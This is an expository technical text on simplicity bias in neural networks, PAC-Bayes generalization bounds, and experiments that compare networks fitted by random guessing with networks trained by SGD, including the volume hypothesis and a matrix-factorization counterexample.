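Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so an even distribution over weights can be a very uneven distribution over functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, measured this on a network small enough to identify each function. It had seven binary inputs, one binary output, and two hidden layers of 40 units, with about 2,000 weights in total. There are 128 possible input combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are about 3×10³⁸ possible functions.

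If random weights produced all these functions equally often, 100 million random networks would almost certainly compute 100 million different functions. In the experiment, some functions appeared many times, and their frequencies spanned as many powers of ten as a sample of that size can reveal. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the result.

The frequent functions were also simple, a tendency called simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for strings with repeating patterns, and all the frequent functions had low values. Trained networks of this kind also generalized well when the target function was simple and badly when it was random.

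### The bound for zero training error

Let U be the set of functions that fit all m training labels, and let P(U) be the probability that a network with random weights computes one of them. Let Q be P restricted to U, as in the function-based bound that Zhang and Louis tested. The training error of Q is zero and its KL divergence from P is −ln P(U), so a bound that McAllester published in 1998 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

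R(Q) ≤ ( ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ) + 2·ln m + 1 ) / m.

One can read this as a finite-class bound. Drawing random networks until one fits the data takes about 1/P(U) attempts on average. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains that this resembles picking a predictor from a class of about 1/P(U) members, so −ln P(U) takes the place of ln|H|.

The KL divergence is −ln P(U) whether P is a distribution over weights or over functions. This bound improves on the 2017 bound because its Q covers every network that fits the data, whereas Dziugaite and Roy's Q was a normal distribution around a single solution. P can therefore be centered at zero, which gave much worse bounds with their kind of Q.

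Nobody can measure P(U) directly for thousands of images, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with a Gaussian process in place of the network, as Zhang and Louis later did, plus a second approximation for yes-or-no labels. On ten MNIST images, where direct sampling is possible, the Gaussian process produced each labeling about as often as a real network with random weights did. The table shows the results, in percent, for two-class versions of three datasets with 10,000 training images each. The last column replaces the right-hand side K of the formula with the tighter 1 − e^(−K).

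| Dataset | Network | Test error | Bound | Tighter form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3 | 14.4 | 13.4 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0 | 66.4 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1 | 73.0 | 51.8 |

For the convolutional network on MNIST, the bound implies that P(U) is roughly 10^(−600). Guessing every label at random would succeed with probability 10^(−3010), so a random network is far more likely to produce the real labels than random guessing is. The CIFAR-10 bounds are barely better than guessing, or no better. When Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, the bound rose along with the test error.

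Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, proved a version of the bound that holds with high probability for a single network drawn from Q, whereas the earlier one limited only the average error over Q. They tested it on 19 architectures and five image datasets, and it tracked how test error changed with the dataset, architecture and training set size. They concede that it cannot capture the effect of a network's width.

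### The assumption about training

The theorem covers networks drawn from Q. To apply it to networks trained by SGD, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the region of zero training error "close to uniformly", and so finds each function about as often as random drawing would. They checked this on one simple function of seven inputs, where SGD and random drawing both gave an average error of 5.8%.

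In another, less reassuring check, the weights of networks trained by SGD had a variance about ten times smaller than that of P. Giving P the smaller variance pushed the bound above 50% even for uncorrupted labels. They took this as a possible sign that SGD favors good solutions more strongly than random sampling does.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption on a larger scale. They trained a fully connected network to separate even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They counted two networks as the same function if their labels agreed on all 100. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights, and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process restricted to functions that fit the training data.

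About 10³⁰ labelings of the test images are possible, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the results, whether the networks came from SGD or from random sampling. The labelings that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the random samples, and each usually had a similar probability under both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling, so SGD had no advantage here.

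This agreement is less striking than it seems given the 10³⁰ possible labelings. Both methods label about 98 of the 100 images correctly, and only about 167,000 labelings have three errors or fewer. Mingard and colleagues also found that multiplying the error rates of the individual images predicted the probability of a whole labeling fairly well. The result therefore mostly shows that the same images are hard for both methods, to about the same degree. That is still evidence for the assumption, because a strong preference specific to SGD would probably change the error rates.

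The choice of optimizer had smaller effects. Adagrad, a variant of SGD, reached an error of 1.53% when training continued long after the network had fitted the data. On a small set of radar measurements, the optimizer Adam had an error of 4.59%, compared with 5.41% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture's bias matters more than the optimizer's.

Other comparisons of training methods support the same conclusion. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained one convolutional network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that do not follow the gradient. All 13 methods produced networks that generalized far better than a linear model. Lotfi and colleagues compared their compression bounds for SGD and for full-batch training, which uses every example at each step, so its steps are not random. On MNIST,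 the bounds were 11.55% for SGD and 11.20% for full-batch training.

Both training methods follow the gradient, so their near-equal bounds show only that the noise in SGD is not essential. The noise may still help a little. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that training with small batches gave flatter minima than training with large ones, and a test error 1.61 percentage points lower. Mingard and colleagues found that changing the learning rate could compensate for the effect of batch size.

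### Training by guessing

The most direct test is to fit the training data without gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) used a method they called guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. Each resulting network is a draw from P restricted to U, which is exactly the distribution that the PAC-Bayes bound covers.

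The number of guesses needed to fit the training set grows quickly with its size. If a random network labeled 32 images in two classes by coin toss, it would label them all correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Chiang and colleagues therefore used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, with LeNet, a small convolutional network that has more than 10,000 weights. This network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

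Random guessing found networks that predicted about as well as those trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weights that fit the data, good solutions take up far more volume than bad ones. For larger training sets, they used a search that changes one weight at a time without computing gradients, and the networks it found also generalized similarly to those trained by SGD.

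They compared only networks with similar losses, measured after rescaling every network's weights. They rescaled because, once a ReLU network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they say that SGD would do much better without grouping networks by loss, because most networks found by guessing have higher losses.

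#### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn them uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first fits the data. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some training images.

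Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks by each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With starting weights at the standard scale, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because scaling a layer's weights in a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

They also ran SGD starting from networks found by guessing, which already fitted all the training images. This improved test accuracy in almost every case. So in this experiment, most of the volume of weights that fit the training images generalizes much worse than the weights SGD finds.

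Peleg and Hein widened three kinds of networks and trained them on up to 32 images. SGD improved with width, while guessing stayed about the same. The probability P(U) that a random network fits the training data also stayed the same, so a bound based on −ln P(U) would be the same at every width and would not reflect the improvement that makes very wide networks attractive. Deeper networks did worse with guessing, and the same or worse with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture and the benefit of width to SGD.

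### Do the two methods converge with more data?

Experiments with 16 images may reveal little about the networks people use. Pakman and colleagues point out that a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used much larger training sets, supported the volume hypothesis. In many of the study's examples, most networks with low training loss, measured by volume in parameter space, predicted at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. But in one example, this held only for networks that were not too wide.

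Pakman and colleagues studied intermediate-sized training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Guessing networks at random is infeasible at these sizes, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It changes a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favors combinations with low current estimates, and the estimates are accurate once it visits all combinations about equally often. The longest run took 645 hours.

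Every weight was either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite and could be counted. The table shows test errors, in percent, for the smallest network studied, which has about 76,000 weights. The column for random fits gives the most common test error among networks with no training errors.

| Dataset | Training images | Random fits | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
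| MNIST | 30 | 71.5 | 41.3 | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 33.4 | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 68.3 | 41.2 | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 37.9 | 23.5 | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 32.7 | 23.6 | 9.1 |

Gradient descent's advantage in percentage points shrank by more than half as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. Results were similar for a wider network and a deeper one, except that gradient descent's advantage in the deeper network rose again on MNIST between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as data accumulate.

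The ratio of the errors supports this conclusion only in part. On Fashion-MNIST, random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600. On MNIST, the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. Both methods make fewer errors with more data, so a smaller difference in percentage points does not necessarily mean that they are becoming equivalent. It is not known whether their error rates would match at 60,000 images, or with ordinary weights.

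Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a basic explanation. Which solutions count as good depends on unseen data, so saying that good solutions take up most of the volume nearly restates that networks generalize. Simplicity bias is a property of the architecture and the distribution of its weights, and researchers can measure it before seeing any data. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias.

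### Small networks inside large ones

One theoretical explanation for why random fits can generalize assumes that a small "teacher" network computes the true labels. A large network can contain a copy of the teacher with the other units switched off, and the weights of those units can be set in many ways. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) used this to show that typical large networks that fit the data generalize if a small teacher exists. Their result for deep networks required weights from a finite set of values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended it to continuous weights.

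A network with 1,000 units per hidden layer can reproduce a teacher with 10 units per layer if 10 units in each layer imitate the teacher's and the other 990 have negative biases that keep their output at zero. The weights that leave these 990 units can then take any value. Of the million weights between two layers, only the 10,000 that leave the imitating units have to stay within narrow ranges, so only these 10,000 add to −ln P(U).

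For a teacher with w units per layer and a large network with W units in each of D layers, the risk is therefore small once m is much larger than w·W·D, up to the teacher's depth and logarithmic factors. A bound based on counting all the weights would require m to exceed W²·D. The result holds without knowledge of the teacher, so it applies with the smallest teacher that fits.

This result does not give a useful bound for MNIST-sized networks. Madhow and Wang's construction also restricts every weight attached to an input, and a first layer of 600 units has 470,400 of those. Even one nat per weight would come to 8.6 nats per training image, far more than a useful bound allows. The guarantee also gets worse with width, whereas wide networks tend to predict better in practice.

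Madhow and Wang proved that random networks that fit the training data can still generalize when some labels are wrong. The proof adds a few units to the teacher network. These units memorize the corrupted examples, each within a tiny region, and leave the rest of the function unchanged. The upper bound on the risk is roughly the width times the share of wrong labels. With 100 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, the bound is already 100%.

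### A case where guessing provably fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares guessing and gradient descent on matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The table has low rank, meaning a few rows and columns determine all of it. The model represents the table as a product of weight matrices. The model's depth is the number of matrices, and its width is the size of the inner ones.

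In one experiment, the table had 25 entries and rank one, so nine numbers determined it. The training data were 15 weighted sums of the entries. These are enough for a learner biased toward low rank, but they leave ten degrees of freedom undetermined for a learner with no bias.

As the width grows, the entries of a random product behave increasingly like independent normal variables. Fixing the 15 sums then gives no information about the ten remaining directions. Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights still recovers the table. An earlier theorem guarantees this recovery for two layers under a standard condition on the weighted sums, so this is the first proven case in which guessing is worse than gradient descent.

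Depth has the opposite effect because a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so a deep model is biased toward the right kind of table before it is fitted to any data. For a rank-one table, the probability that guessing fails provably falls in proportion to 1/depth. In experiments with up to ten layers, guessing approached the performance of gradient descent.

The width result does not contradict the theorem about teachers. Alexander and colleagues hold the number of examples fixed while the width grows, and the bound of w·W·D/m also becomes useless in that case. Their first theorem excludes ReLU units and requires a training loss below a fixed threshold rather than a perfect fit. Their second theorem applies only to models without nonlinear units and, unlike the first, rescales the random weights.

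In the wide model, a prior of random weights does not favor low rank, so no bound based on it can explain why gradient descent succeeds. A useful prior would have to favor the solutions that gradient descent tends to find, as a data-dependent prior does.
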